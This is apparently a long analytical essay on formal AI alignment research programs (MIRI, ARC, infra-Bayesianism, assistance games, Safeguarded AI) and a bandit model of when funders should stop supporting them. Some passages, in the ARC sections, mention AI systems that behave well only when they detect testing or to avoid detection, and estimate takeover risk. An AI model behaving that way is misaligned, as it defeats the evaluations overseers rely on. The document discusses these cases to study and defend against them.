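Thomas Kwa worked on a separate theory project at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, which he described in the online dialogue *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023). Nate Soares mentored the small team of mostly inexperienced researchers part-time. They started with what Soares calls the sharp left turn, the possibility that an AI system's abilities will extend to new situations while its alignment does not. They ended up studying how an idealized goal-directed agent would think.

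For most of the year, the team would examine a problem, find it was intractable or not what they wanted, and abandon it after a few days to months. Kwa felt they learned very little from these attempts. By about March 2023, Kwa had decided that the project was not producing enough concrete problems and switched to part-time work. It was also unclear how success would make AI safer.

Feedback came slowly. Soares talked to the team for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. Kwa once asked him what else he would approve of, and they thought of two projects involving existing AI methods. Kwa worked on these intermittently for a few months without much progress, then asked Soares for advice and learned that he had never been very excited about either. Peter Barnett, another member of the team, thought they had often lost several months to work that Soares did not find promising.

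Useful criticism also came late. Near the end, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, who pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists to leave many easy discoveries. Seeing this required no experiment or new theorem, so the team might have learned it in the first few months by asking.

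Kwa compared the project with work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. Researchers there had also started from two ideas that seemed to conflict. Theorems show that behavior alone can't reveal what people want, but people often guess one another's wishes quite well. The Berkeley researchers moved on fairly quickly to ordinary theory and experiments, while Kwa's team never reached that stage. Kwa guessed that the Berkeley problem was simpler, and thought that line of research had not led far either. Even so, a long search for a precise question is a warning sign, and a count of abandoned ideas would not reveal it.

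Other members of the team had a better experience. Jeremy Gillen learned more in six months there than in any other part of life, and thought that turning vague puzzles into concrete problems was a large part of the skill they were meant to learn. But Gillen also called the project a failure if judged by whether it solved any part of alignment.

As an example of how the work went, Gillen described the team's attempt to build a simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. The first version couldn't plan to gather evidence. To fix this, the agent had to model its own future planning, which led the team to the problems behind Vingean reflection and logical induction. The team had started somewhere else and run into the same problems, which is encouraging because it suggests that MIRI had not simply invented them. But it also left the team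 facing questions that MIRI had published in 2014.

Soares replied that the dialogue left out some context. He had been willing to fund the project but reluctant to give it much attention, and most of the hope for it came from other people. Kwa agreed that the team should have had more research experience. The team's lack of results is therefore weak evidence about what MIRI's best theorists could have done with their own problems.

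### How secrecy hides a stall

MIRI kept the research on Kwa's project private out of concern that Soares's way of thinking would spread through the alignment community to companies such as OpenAI and help them build more powerful AI. A theory of intelligence good enough to make AI safer might well help make it more powerful too.

But secrecy also kept from donors most of the evidence they could have used to detect a stall. In December 2019, MIRI told them that the 2017 research directions were making steady progress, and in December 2020 that these had largely failed. Donors could not check either statement against the research. MIRI's published work helped little, because MIRI warned that it was not representative of its research as a whole.

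Secrecy also made it harder for the researchers to get feedback. Soares withheld most of his detailed ideas from Kwa's team, and the members needed his permission to share the ones he did tell them. Since they were trying to learn his way of thinking, they had trouble telling which of their own ideas depended on his. They would have needed a long conversation to sort this out before sharing anything, which discouraged them from sharing. Gillen considered the rules basically reasonable, but Kwa thought the team had been too cautious.

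Demski had a similar experience, and thought that secret research at MIRI had gone significantly more slowly because it lacked the feedback that public research gets. There was always an idea that something would happen if the researchers found a good enough result, but it was never clear to Demski what.

Kwa suggested working publicly until results become impressive and only then going private, because a breakthrough is unlikely to arrive all at once. Researchers who consider even this too risky could show everything to a few trusted outsiders, who would tell funders whether the program is getting closer to its target. Otherwise, funders have to rely on the program's leaders to notice and admit that it has stalled, as MIRI's leaders did about three years after the work began.

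### The case for continuing

A reader commenting on MIRI's 2024 strategy update thought it was too pessimistic about technical work. The reader estimated that only about 10 to 20 people had ever looked for original approaches to the alignment problem, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists in the late 1800s also shared an assumption, the idea of absolute rest. Because they could not give it up, they spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they believed filled space and carried light. Einstein then made several major advances in a single year. The reader argued that important new ideas often look like one person doing something strange until the finished work appears, and that more people with different assumptions should try.

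Few people have worked on the problem, which is a good reason not to conclude that it can't be solved. The argument from sudden breakthroughs is weaker, because people remember Einstein and forget most of the strange projects that led nowhere. Physicists also had precise measurements that could rule out a wrong theory, whereas people who study idealized agents have few examples of the systems they want to understand. Even if sudden advances are common in a field, one may not come before a deadline.

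Agent foundations researchers have also influenced how other people think about AI. The Berkeley center's researchers took up corrigibility, a topic in MIRI's agenda, and the off-switch game is part of that work. The idea that existing theories leave us confused about agency has spread so widely that people now use it to justify a range of research agendas. *We are confused about agency* criticizes this habit, partly because it is unclear whether "we" means all of humanity, the researchers or just the person making the claim. It is also hard to hold anyone to the goal of reducing confusion, since almost any new idea could count as progress. Defenders reply that the confusion consists of specific faults in the standard theory of rational choice, and that these faults are clues to a better theory. The five-and-ten problem is one such fault, and a solution to it would be easier to recognize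 than a general reduction in confusion.

People who know the field still disagreed about its value in 2026. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, praised the early theoretical work in a retrospective on AI alignment. An early contributor, whom Barasz and colleagues credit with the main result of their paper on program cooperation, replied that agent foundations was an "extremely fun field" of mathematics and philosophy. The contributor did not think it had much connection to the alignment of AI systems now in development, and left it to others to decide whether it should be funded. That judgment deserves some weight because the contributor enjoys the work and had reason to defend it.

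Ngo is more hopeful. In a sequel, *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Ngo suggests that MIRI and some of its critics shared a mistake. Both seemed to assume that an understanding of intelligence would be valuable mainly for building a safe AI system from scratch. Ngo wants to use that understanding to align neural networks that companies have built without it.

Ngo also argues that more practical alignment research often sped up AI development, as when OpenAI's alignment researchers worked on methods that went into ChatGPT. If Ngo is right, counting only useful results is unfair to agent foundations, which probably did less of this harm. But that would not show that the theory works. Ngo's proposal replaces the old bridge assumption with a new one, and the best support for it would be the kind of case the assessor looked for in 2017, in which the theory helped someone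 explain or fix a problem in a real AI system.

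## Formal alignment agendas under way in 2025 and 2026

MIRI gave up on agent foundations mainly because its leaders expected to run out of time. Other researchers have seen the same forecasts but are still trying to solve parts of alignment with mathematics. Four of their programs have records that outsiders can check.

| Program | Target | Bridge assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | An algorithm that reads a trained network and estimates how often it will do something catastrophic | Methods that work on random networks can be adapted as training adds structure |
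| Learning-theoretic agenda | Guarantees for agents that learn about a world too complex for them to model | Advanced AI systems will resemble these agents, or developers can build ones that do |
| Assistance games | A machine that helps a person whose goals it has to infer | People's behavior reveals their goals in roughly the way the model assumes |
| Safeguarded AI | A machine-checked proof that what an AI system proposes to do meets a safety requirement | The mathematical model of the world includes everything that matters for safety |

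All four programs have produced work since the start of 2025, so counting papers won't show whether one has stalled. More useful questions are what the members promised and by when, which of the hard parts they have made progress on, and what they would accept as failure.

### Estimating rare failures from a network's weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit. Its founder, Paul Christiano, co-wrote the 2014 paper on programs that cooperate by proof and returned to lead ARC in 2026. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in Shallow Review's 2025 survey of AI safety research, estimated that one to ten people worked full-time on ARC's agenda.

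A developer can estimate how often an AI system does something disastrous by running it on many inputs and counting the disasters. This works poorly when disasters are rare, and a capable system may notice that it is being tested and behave well. ARC wants an algorithm that estimates the frequency from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a chance of one in a million. Observing one such catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who understood the structure could estimate each chance separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

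ARC had no benchmark for its methods until 2025, when it adopted the "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that for any type of network, some estimator does at least as well as sampling in the same computing time if it also gets a short explanation of the network's structure. For example, in the time it takes to run a network 10,000 times, sampling can estimate a probability near one half with a typical error of half a percentage point. To meet this standard, ARC's estimator has to be at least that accurate in the same time. The explanation may be as large as the network and doesn't have to make sense to a person.

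The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not managed to define exactly. Roughly, it may never assume that untested inputs will behave like tested ones. Suppose a simple analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but 100 of its 2^*n* possible inputs are tested and all give 1. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator without an explanation for the pattern must give 100/2^*n*.

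The first version of the principle had a loophole because it let the explanation contain the answer. ARC closed the loophole by requiring good answers to questions chosen at random. This change made the conjecture harder to satisfy, unlike the repairs Lakatos objected to, which made a claim easier to defend.

ARC's clearest result is about networks with random weights. Consider a single neuron that outputs max(*x*, 0), where *x* follows a standard bell curve. Its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would need about 340,000 inputs to get a typical error of 0.001, while the formula needs none. Deeper in a network, the signals reaching each neuron are correlated and no longer follow an exact bell curve. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, handled this by calculating each layer's averages, correlations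 and further departures from the bell curve from those of the layer before. For a network with *n* neurons in each layer and a squared error of about ε², they proved that the time needed grows in proportion to

*n*²/ε² for sampling

*n*/ε² for their method

The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a strict enough accuracy target, and neurons with polynomial activation functions. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 ordinary neurons, the method beat sampling, sometimes by a factor of more than 100, across computing budgets that ranged over a factor of ten million. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer, and rare events are the ones ARC cares about.

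ARC announced in 2025 that it had a proof sketch of this result and hoped to publish within months. The paper appeared in May 2026. The method becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows no faster than (*L*/*n*)^*K*, where *L* is the number of hidden layers and *K* measures how much detail the method tracks. With *K* = 3, doubling the depth could make the squared error eight times as large.

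In 2026 ARC opened a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to do better on networks with eight hidden layers. Contestants may use any method, including sampling. ARC strongly expects the best entries to avoid sampling, so a winning entry that used sampling would count against its view.

### What ARC cannot yet explain

A random network has learned nothing, so it doesn't test whether ARC can explain what a network has learned. *Low probability estimation*, an October 2025 talk, describes how the team moved to random networks after earlier work on small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Moving to a simpler problem can be good strategy, but it can also start a decline like that of Carnap's inductive logic, which ended with problems about colored balls in an urn. ARC is betting that it can first build good estimators for random networks and then adapt them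 with each step of training.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks, shows how far ARC's research still has to go. One family of networks learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC fully understands a network with 10 weights that handles lists of two numbers. By checking the signs and sizes of the weights, its researchers worked out that the network errs on about one in 13,000 lists, which would have taken tens of thousands of samples to find by testing. They more or less understand a network with 32 weights. They have put substantial effort into one with 432 weights, which handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. They can't yet estimate that accuracy from the weights as efficiently as by sampling, and ARC would consider doing so a major research breakthrough. The largest language models have more than a trillion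 weights, over two billion times as many as this network.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, published a list of deeper difficulties in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). He worried most that some of what a network does has no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and the reasons for that lie in American history. Anyone explaining the network has to accept such facts as given. But if they can also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as given, their explanation can't expose a model that behaves well only to avoid detection.

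Matolcsi also saw no way to decide what deserves explaining. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An algorithm rewarded for finding deep explanations might use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that produces deceptive plans. One of ARC's researchers first hoped to postpone the question of unexplained facts, but then agreed that no realistic application could avoid it.

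ARC changed its position by 2026 and now holds that everything inside a purely computational system needs explaining. For example, the estimator should be able to predict how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen. It may take only facts about the outside world from data, preferably simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" would not qualify because it is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC's reply gives a clearer rule than Matolcsi had to work with, but ARC has not tested the rule and doesn't plan to until it can explain networks in simpler settings. Matolcsi thanked ARC for the update but no longer followed the work closely enough to judge it.

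Other parts of the plan are less developed. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account that ARC published in 2026, describes the hope of detecting when a model gets a good score for the wrong reasons. Nobody has turned that hope into an exact conjecture. ARC has also spent little time working out what quantity to estimate, although its method needs a mathematical function that scores outcomes as good or bad.

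ARC is unusually willing to discuss failure. According to the same account, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into a better estimate, and continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag". In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete. He thinks it very likely that all computational behavior has an explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is about as easy as training the network. If the program is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months. ARC is also willing to drop any method whose compute requirements grow faster than those of training.

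ARC has a sharper target than it had in 2024 and has delivered a result it promised, so calling it stalled would be wrong. But its progress has come mostly on random networks, which is a warning sign. According to Matolcsi, ARC was already studying a small network for finding the second-largest number by January 2025, and in the second half of 2026 Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks. Supporters can reply that ARC always meant to tackle the random case first and that its estimators for that case are still improving. They can also justify the work without a high chance of success. Christiano estimates that it would cut a 20 percent risk of an AI takeover to 19.6 percent, and considers that a good return for a small team.

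### Learning in a world too big to model

Vanessa Kosoy leads the learning-theoretic agenda, which treats alignment as a learning problem. An AI system has to learn what its user wants and how the world works, while other people and systems are learning about it. Kosoy wants to prove that such a system will serve its user well.

Most theorems about learning assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner starts with. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) explain why this assumption fails when learners interact with each other. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other is using some strategy from a known list. A strategy that can learn to play well against everything on the list may be too complicated to be on it. If Alice uses such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false.

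Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, is meant for this situation. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives a probability to every complete description of the world and maximizes its average payoff. An infra-Bayesian agent can use hypotheses that describe only part of the world. It assumes the worst about the rest and picks the action whose worst case is best. Suppose an agent can take $4 or bet on a machine that pays $10 when a red light comes on, and it knows only that the chance of red is between 0.3 and 0.8. A Bayesian agent that settles on 0.55 values the bet at $5.50 and takes it. An infra-Bayesian agent values the bet at $3 and takes the $4. When an infra-Bayesian agent learns something that rules out a possible future, it keeps a record of what that future was worth, so that its later choices still fit the plan it would have made at the start.

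Theorists measure a learner by its regret, the difference between what it earns and what it could have guaranteed itself if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* extended the most general known theory of regret to infra-Bayesian agents, though with somewhat looser bounds. Their algorithm forms its beliefs in much the same way as logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. MIRI had designed logical induction for a different problem, so the similarity is a good sign under Zahar's version of Lakatos's test.

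These results left open how much computing the learner needs. In 2024 Kosoy released a paper on a simple kind of repeated choice, describing a learner whose regret over *T* rounds grows like √*T*. Ignoring constants, it loses about 100 units over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 over a million, so the average loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The paper put no limit on the time needed to calculate each move. In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which the calculation is fast and the regret is nearly the same. They also proved that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard.

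These proofs, like Bylander's about planning, concern only the worst case. Planning researchers could learn from many practical problems that typical cases were easier, but there are hardly any practical problems on which to test infra-Bayesian learners.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues present what they describe as the first working example of such an agent. It handles problems with a few possible outcomes, where one choice has no lasting effect on the next. It had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents, but this is weak evidence because an agent designed to do well in the worst case ought to win on that measure. It also took only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. That is somewhat better evidence because the problem is much older than the theory, although Kosoy's agenda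 included such problems from early on. The main achievement is that researchers can now run the formalism and see where it fails.

The agenda's target has not changed. On the AXRP podcast (2021), Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism as a way to deal with learners whose hypotheses leave out the truth, and the 2026 papers are still about that problem. Researchers also seem to be following a plan, moving from definitions to regret bounds to computing time to a small program and removing an unrealistic assumption at each step.

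The agenda has no date by which a particular result is due. Kosoy once gave better than even odds that a fairly good theory of deep learning would exist within a decade, but that forecast covered a whole field. It is hard to name a result whose absence by, say, 2028 would show that the agenda had failed. A reasonable candidate would be a fast learning algorithm for problems in which today's choice changes tomorrow's options, since nearly every task of interest is like that. On present evidence the program is slow, with only a few people working on it, and its distance from real AI systems is a bigger concern than its rate of progress. Its supporters can answer that theorists learn which systems are worth building by finding the boundary between easy and hard cases.

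### Should theorists of agency run experiments?

Aryal and colleagues count their work as part of agent foundations, a field in which many people would not have thought of building anything. The researcher Alex Altair defended this attitude in *Agent foundations* (2025). Altair wrote that the field studies something real, powerful agents, but does so almost entirely with mathematics. Such agents don't exist yet, and creating one to experiment on would be far too dangerous. Altair also thought that current AI models don't display what the field studies. In Altair's view, researchers lack an understanding of facts they already have.

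Altair's main example was the theory of computation. In 1936, Turing worked out what machines can and can't compute, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, and no experiment would have helped with the proofs. Much of the theory of quantum computing also came before the hardware.

One reader of the post replied that people remember the mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger amount that didn't. Computation may be a rare case of an intuitive idea with a neat formal definition, and nobody knows yet whether agency is another. The reader also disagreed that there is nothing to experiment on. People are intelligent and partly behave like agents, and researchers can question AI models cheaply and as often as they like. If a theory can't explain anything about either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first dangerous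 AI system, which may resemble both.

A defender answered by listing ideas that began as pure thought, including Galileo's work on relative motion, Einstein's on simultaneity, and Schrödinger's prediction that genes are stored in an irregular crystal. The defender added that most experiments lead nowhere too, so a low success rate is no reason to abandon a method whose successes are so valuable. The critic replied that these ideas became accepted knowledge only after people checked them against observations.

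Laudan separated the decision to pursue a theory from the decision to accept it. The defender's examples are good reasons to pursue a theory before anyone can test it, but the critic is right about when to accept one.

Like string theory, this work is very hard to test. But string theorists have no cheap substitute for a bigger collider, while people who study agency can easily examine human beings and language models, even if both are imperfect examples. Altair may be right that an experiment wouldn't help to prove the next theorem, but it could help researchers choose which theorem to prove, for example by showing how current models do and don't behave like agents.

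### Assistance games beyond the off switch

Assistance games have always been closer to experiment. In these games, a person and a machine work toward the same goal, but only the person knows the goal. The machine has to infer it from the person's actions, so it has a reason to ask questions, wait and accept correction. The off-switch game is a very small example. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, has promoted assistance games as a general replacement for machines that pursue a fixed objective.

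For years the main obstacle was computing, because the machine has to plan while considering every goal the person might have, and the number of possible goals grows very quickly. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, published *AssistanceZero*, in which an assistant tries to help a person build a house in the game Minecraft without having seen the design, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the person's next actions and the value of the assistant's own actions, and combined it with the kind of search used by the game-playing program AlphaZero. This assistant did better than ones trained by standard reinforcement learning or by imitation, and it reduced the number of actions that human players needed to finish a building.

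This is progress on an obstacle that researchers had long recognized. The problem is still a toy one, in which the goal is an arrangement of blocks and the researchers had examples of the houses people might want. The bridge assumption is also less likely to hold outside the game. Someone placing a block nearly always wants it there, but what people ask of a chatbot often differs from what would be good for them. In the revised off-switch calculation, the case for deferring to people weakens quickly when they make mistakes.

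Critics have called assistance games mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning, because companies don't train language models this way. At least one source cited for that view doesn't support it, because its author criticized the research without calling it irrelevant. *AssistanceZero* is the best available answer to these critics, since it trains deep networks to play an assistance game. A fairer criticism is that no major developer has adopted the method, ten years after the first papers. The 2025 survey by Arb Research lists the aim as understanding what can go wrong when people are involved in training a model, and then building tools that make it easier for the model to learn what they want. This aim is more modest than replacing the standard design of AI, and the program is more likely to achieve it. Neither aim has a deadline or an agreed sign of failure.

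In a January 2026 interview with Handelsblatt, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, Russell also argued that companies developing superintelligence should have to prove that it is safe and benefits people. He added that it is hard to define exactly what "safe" means for AI, but fairly easy for an airplane.

### Proofs of safety and the Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to make such proofs possible with its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme grew out of ideas that its first director, David Dalrymple, presented with Russell and others in the 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper calls for a mathematical model of the part of the world an AI system will affect, an exact statement of what must not happen there, and a program that checks a proof that it won't happen.

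The proof would usually be about what the AI system proposes to do rather than about its neural network, because networks are harder to prove things about. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that proofs about networks often require showing that some hidden pattern is absent, which mathematicians find very hard. For example, nearly everyone believes that the digits of π are evenly spread, but nobody has proved it. A plan for running a power grid can be much simpler than the AI system that wrote it, and the plan's designer can choose a form that is easy to check.

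ARIA's original plan had separate strands for the mathematical tools, for AI systems that would use them, and for trials in areas such as energy and health care. By the end of 2025, ARIA had dropped plans to fund a dedicated organization to develop the AI systems and shifted its emphasis to the tools. General-purpose models were improving so fast at mathematics and programming that a specialized effort seemed less necessary.

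Two facts explain this change of scope better than an attempt to hide a failure would. Outside developers were already supplying one of the parts, and AI systems that write proofs have since become much stronger. The change leaves the programme with the harder half of its problem, which is building an adequate model. A proof that a plan keeps a grid's voltage within limits holds only for the grid in the model. If the model leaves out a faulty sensor, the power may still fail despite a valid proof. MYCIN had the same weakness when a sample came from a mislabeled tube. No theorem can show that a model has left nothing out, and nobody knows how to write the model for a system that talks to millions of people.

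Supporters reply that engineers already certify aircraft and railway signals with imperfect models, and that a written model at least gives critics something specific to challenge. The argument is strong for narrow uses, where a trial can show whether the method is worth its cost. It would be a clear failure if tools for grids or factories turned out too expensive for anyone to use. Success in those uses would be little evidence that the approach can handle a general-purpose assistant, so the two targets need separate records.

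### Who still pays for theory

Funders still support this kind of work. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with £15 million and invited proposals in complexity theory, learning theory and game theory as well as experimental research. Arb Research lists five funders of work on assistance games and related topics, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). ARC was hiring in 2026 and expected to grow rapidly.

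Funders consider theory worth pursuing, but their money is poor evidence that any of these programs is close to its goal. MIRI was well funded in the year it reported that its main project had largely failed.

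## Calculating when to stop: missing results and deadlines

A funder who doesn't want to rely on other funders' opinions can look at how long a program has gone without a promised result. How much that time matters depends on how often people expected results. Five years without a major result is a strong sign of trouble if the members expected one every year, but a weak one if everyone expected one every twenty years. Economists have a simple model for judging how much the time without a result should count. Most of its inputs are guesses, but a funder can use it to see which guesses affect the conclusion.

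### How much silence counts

Economists call a problem a "bandit", after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine, when someone has to keep spending time or money to find out whether an option is any good. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) studies the choice between a safe option, which pays a known amount, and a risky one, which pays at random moments if it is good and never if it is bad. A single payoff therefore proves that the risky option is good, while a long wait for the first one makes it look steadily worse. A 2003 version by Cripps, Keller and Rady mentions a crucial proof, or a finished paper in a longer research agenda, as examples of such a payoff.

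Let *p* be the probability that a formal program is sound, meaning that its approach can work. A milestone is a result that the program's members said in advance would show progress. A sound program reaches milestones at a yearly rate *r*, and an unsound one never reaches any. If *r* is 0.2, a sound program reaches one every five years on average. The chance that it reaches none in *t* years is exp(−*rt*), which is about 0.37 when *rt* is 1.

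After *t* silent years, either the program is sound and has been unlucky, or it is unsound. The probability that it is sound is now

*p*·exp(−*rt*) / (*p*·exp(−*rt*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose a funder starts at *p* = 0.5 with *r* = 0.2. After five years the two explanations have weights of 0.184 and 0.5, so the probability is 0.184/0.684, or 0.27. The table gives the result for other rates and periods.

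| Years without a milestone | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.12 | below 0.01 |

Only the product *rt* matters, which is the average number of milestones a sound program would have produced by then. Each missing milestone divides the odds that the program is sound by about 2.7. At *r* = 0.05, ten years without a result count as half a missing milestone, which is weak evidence against the program. Applying this calculation to MIRI's 2014 agenda or Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda would require inventing a rate, because neither gives dates for particular results.

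### Adding a deadline

A sound program can still be a bad investment if its results come too late. If *q* is the current probability that the program is sound, the chance of a milestone within the next *T* years is

*q* × (1 − exp(−*rT*))

After five years without a milestone at *r* = 0.2, *q* is 0.27. For the same program, the chance of a milestone in the time remaining is then 0.23 with ten years left and 0.09 with two.

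A program that became five times as fast would have a 0.23 chance within two years, the same chance it previously had within ten. One further year without a milestone would also lower the probability more, from 0.27 to 0.12, a drop that would have taken five years at the old rate.

Defenders of a program that has produced no milestones can reply that the work was always going to be slow. If the milestone rate *r* is 0.05 a year rather than 0.2, ten years without a milestone leave the probability that the program can succeed at 0.38 instead of 0.12. But a slower program is also less likely to produce anything soon, so the chance of a milestone in the next two years is about 0.04 at either rate. If ten years remain, the defense is stronger, because the lower rate raises the chance from 0.10 to 0.15. Feyerabend asked why someone who is permitted to wait should not wait a little longer. A funder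 with a short deadline can answer that a rate low enough to explain the lack of results also makes a milestone before the deadline unlikely.

### Comparing the program with other uses of the money

The funder should also multiply the chance of reaching a milestone by the chance that the milestone would be useful. The assessor for Open Philanthropy estimated about a 25 percent chance that a theory like MIRI's would apply to advanced AI. With that figure, the chance of a useful milestone is about 6 percent within ten years and 2 percent within two years. If a one-year experiment with the same budget had a 5 percent chance of an equally useful result, the funder should stay with the theory if ten years remain and switch to the experiment if only two remain.

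This comparison treats the decision as final, but a funder who continues this year can still stop next year. That makes continuing more attractive, because a milestone would show that the program is sound, and the funder can limit the losses if none comes. Cripps and colleagues calculated the probability at which a single funder should switch. Let *s* be the yearly value of the safe option, *g* the average yearly value of a sound program, and *d* the yearly rate at which the funder discounts later benefits. The funder should switch when the probability falls to

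*ds* / ((*d* + *r*)(*g* − *s*) + *ds*)

Suppose a sound program is worth three times as much per year as the alternative, *d* is 0.05 and *r* is 0.2. A funder who compared only this year's expected returns would switch when the probability that the program is sound fell to one third. Starting from a probability of one half, that would take three and a half years without a result. The formula gives a threshold of 0.09, which would take eleven and a half years to reach.

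An uncertain deadline works like a higher discount rate if it is equally likely to arrive at any time and neither option has any value afterward. A funder who expects the deadline in two years on average should raise *d* from 0.05 to 0.55. The threshold then rises to 0.27, and the funder stops after five years.

Several funders who can all see a program's results do worse than one funder acting for all of them, because each would like somebody else to pay for finding out whether the program is sound. Cripps and colleagues proved that when such funders all behave alike, they give up at the same probability of the program being sound as a funder acting alone would, so adding funders doesn't increase the total amount of research. They would gain by agreeing to continue for longer.

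### How much time is left

Forecasts of the deadline vary widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it very close. Its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term means AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

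Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind is more skeptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that a rapid acceleration will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The main disagreement is over whether AI systems can keep speeding up AI research when the supply of computing power is fixed. Erdil doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to expect this, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50 percent. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted the discussion, said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that he expects superintelligence by 2030.

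These dates also move quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 within three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. Yet even under the group's most aggressive model at that time, the acceleration that the group inferred in November had less than a 4 percent chance.

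Since nobody knows the deadline, a funder should average over several possible ones. Suppose the funder gives equal weight to a deadline two years away and one in 2040, fourteen years away. The program with *q* = 0.27 and *r* = 0.2 has a 0.09 chance of reaching a milestone by the earlier deadline and a 0.25 chance by the later one, which averages to 0.17. About three quarters of that average comes from the later deadline. A funder who mostly expects AI to arrive soon may therefore still have reason to support slow theory in case that expectation is wrong. But slow theory has to compete for funding with other projects that would also benefit from more time.

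### AI-written proofs and the cost of a theorem

AI progress that shortens the deadline can also speed up the research. If AI cut the remaining time to a fifth and made the research five times faster, the two effects would cancel out. In mathematics, the speedup has been much larger than fivefold.

Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in titles and abstracts. From 1975 to 2025, mathematicians solved problems in the top 300 at a rate of about 1 percent a year. Since May 2026 the rate has been around 60 percent a year, and the solved problems include the Riemann hypothesis. For the nine problems with usable data, Binder estimates that the computing for a successful solution cost $110 on average. Translating a proof into Lean, a proof checker, cost about $940. A famous problem about the equations of fluid flow cost far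 more, at $2.7 million.

Failed attempts cost money too. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. Roughly one problem in eleven therefore led to a paper. If failures cost as much as successes, Binder's $110 becomes about $1,200 per solved problem. That is still very little compared with the about four months of full-time work that Binder estimates for an ordinary mathematics paper.

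A formal alignment program with a precise conjecture should try to prove it with AI before asking for another three years of salaries. A failed attempt is only weak evidence against the conjecture. Suppose the conjecture has a 50 percent chance of being true, and AI has a 10 percent chance of finding a proof if it is true. One failure lowers the probability that the conjecture is true from 50 to about 47 percent.

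AI can also reach a research program's target by a route that the program's members did not take. In a two-by-two table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both sums are longer but still differ only in their signs. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but nobody knew a fast method for permanents. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni founded the Geometric Complexity Theory program to prove, with algebraic geometry and the mathematics of symmetry, that permanents are harder to calculate. They saw this as a step toward P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

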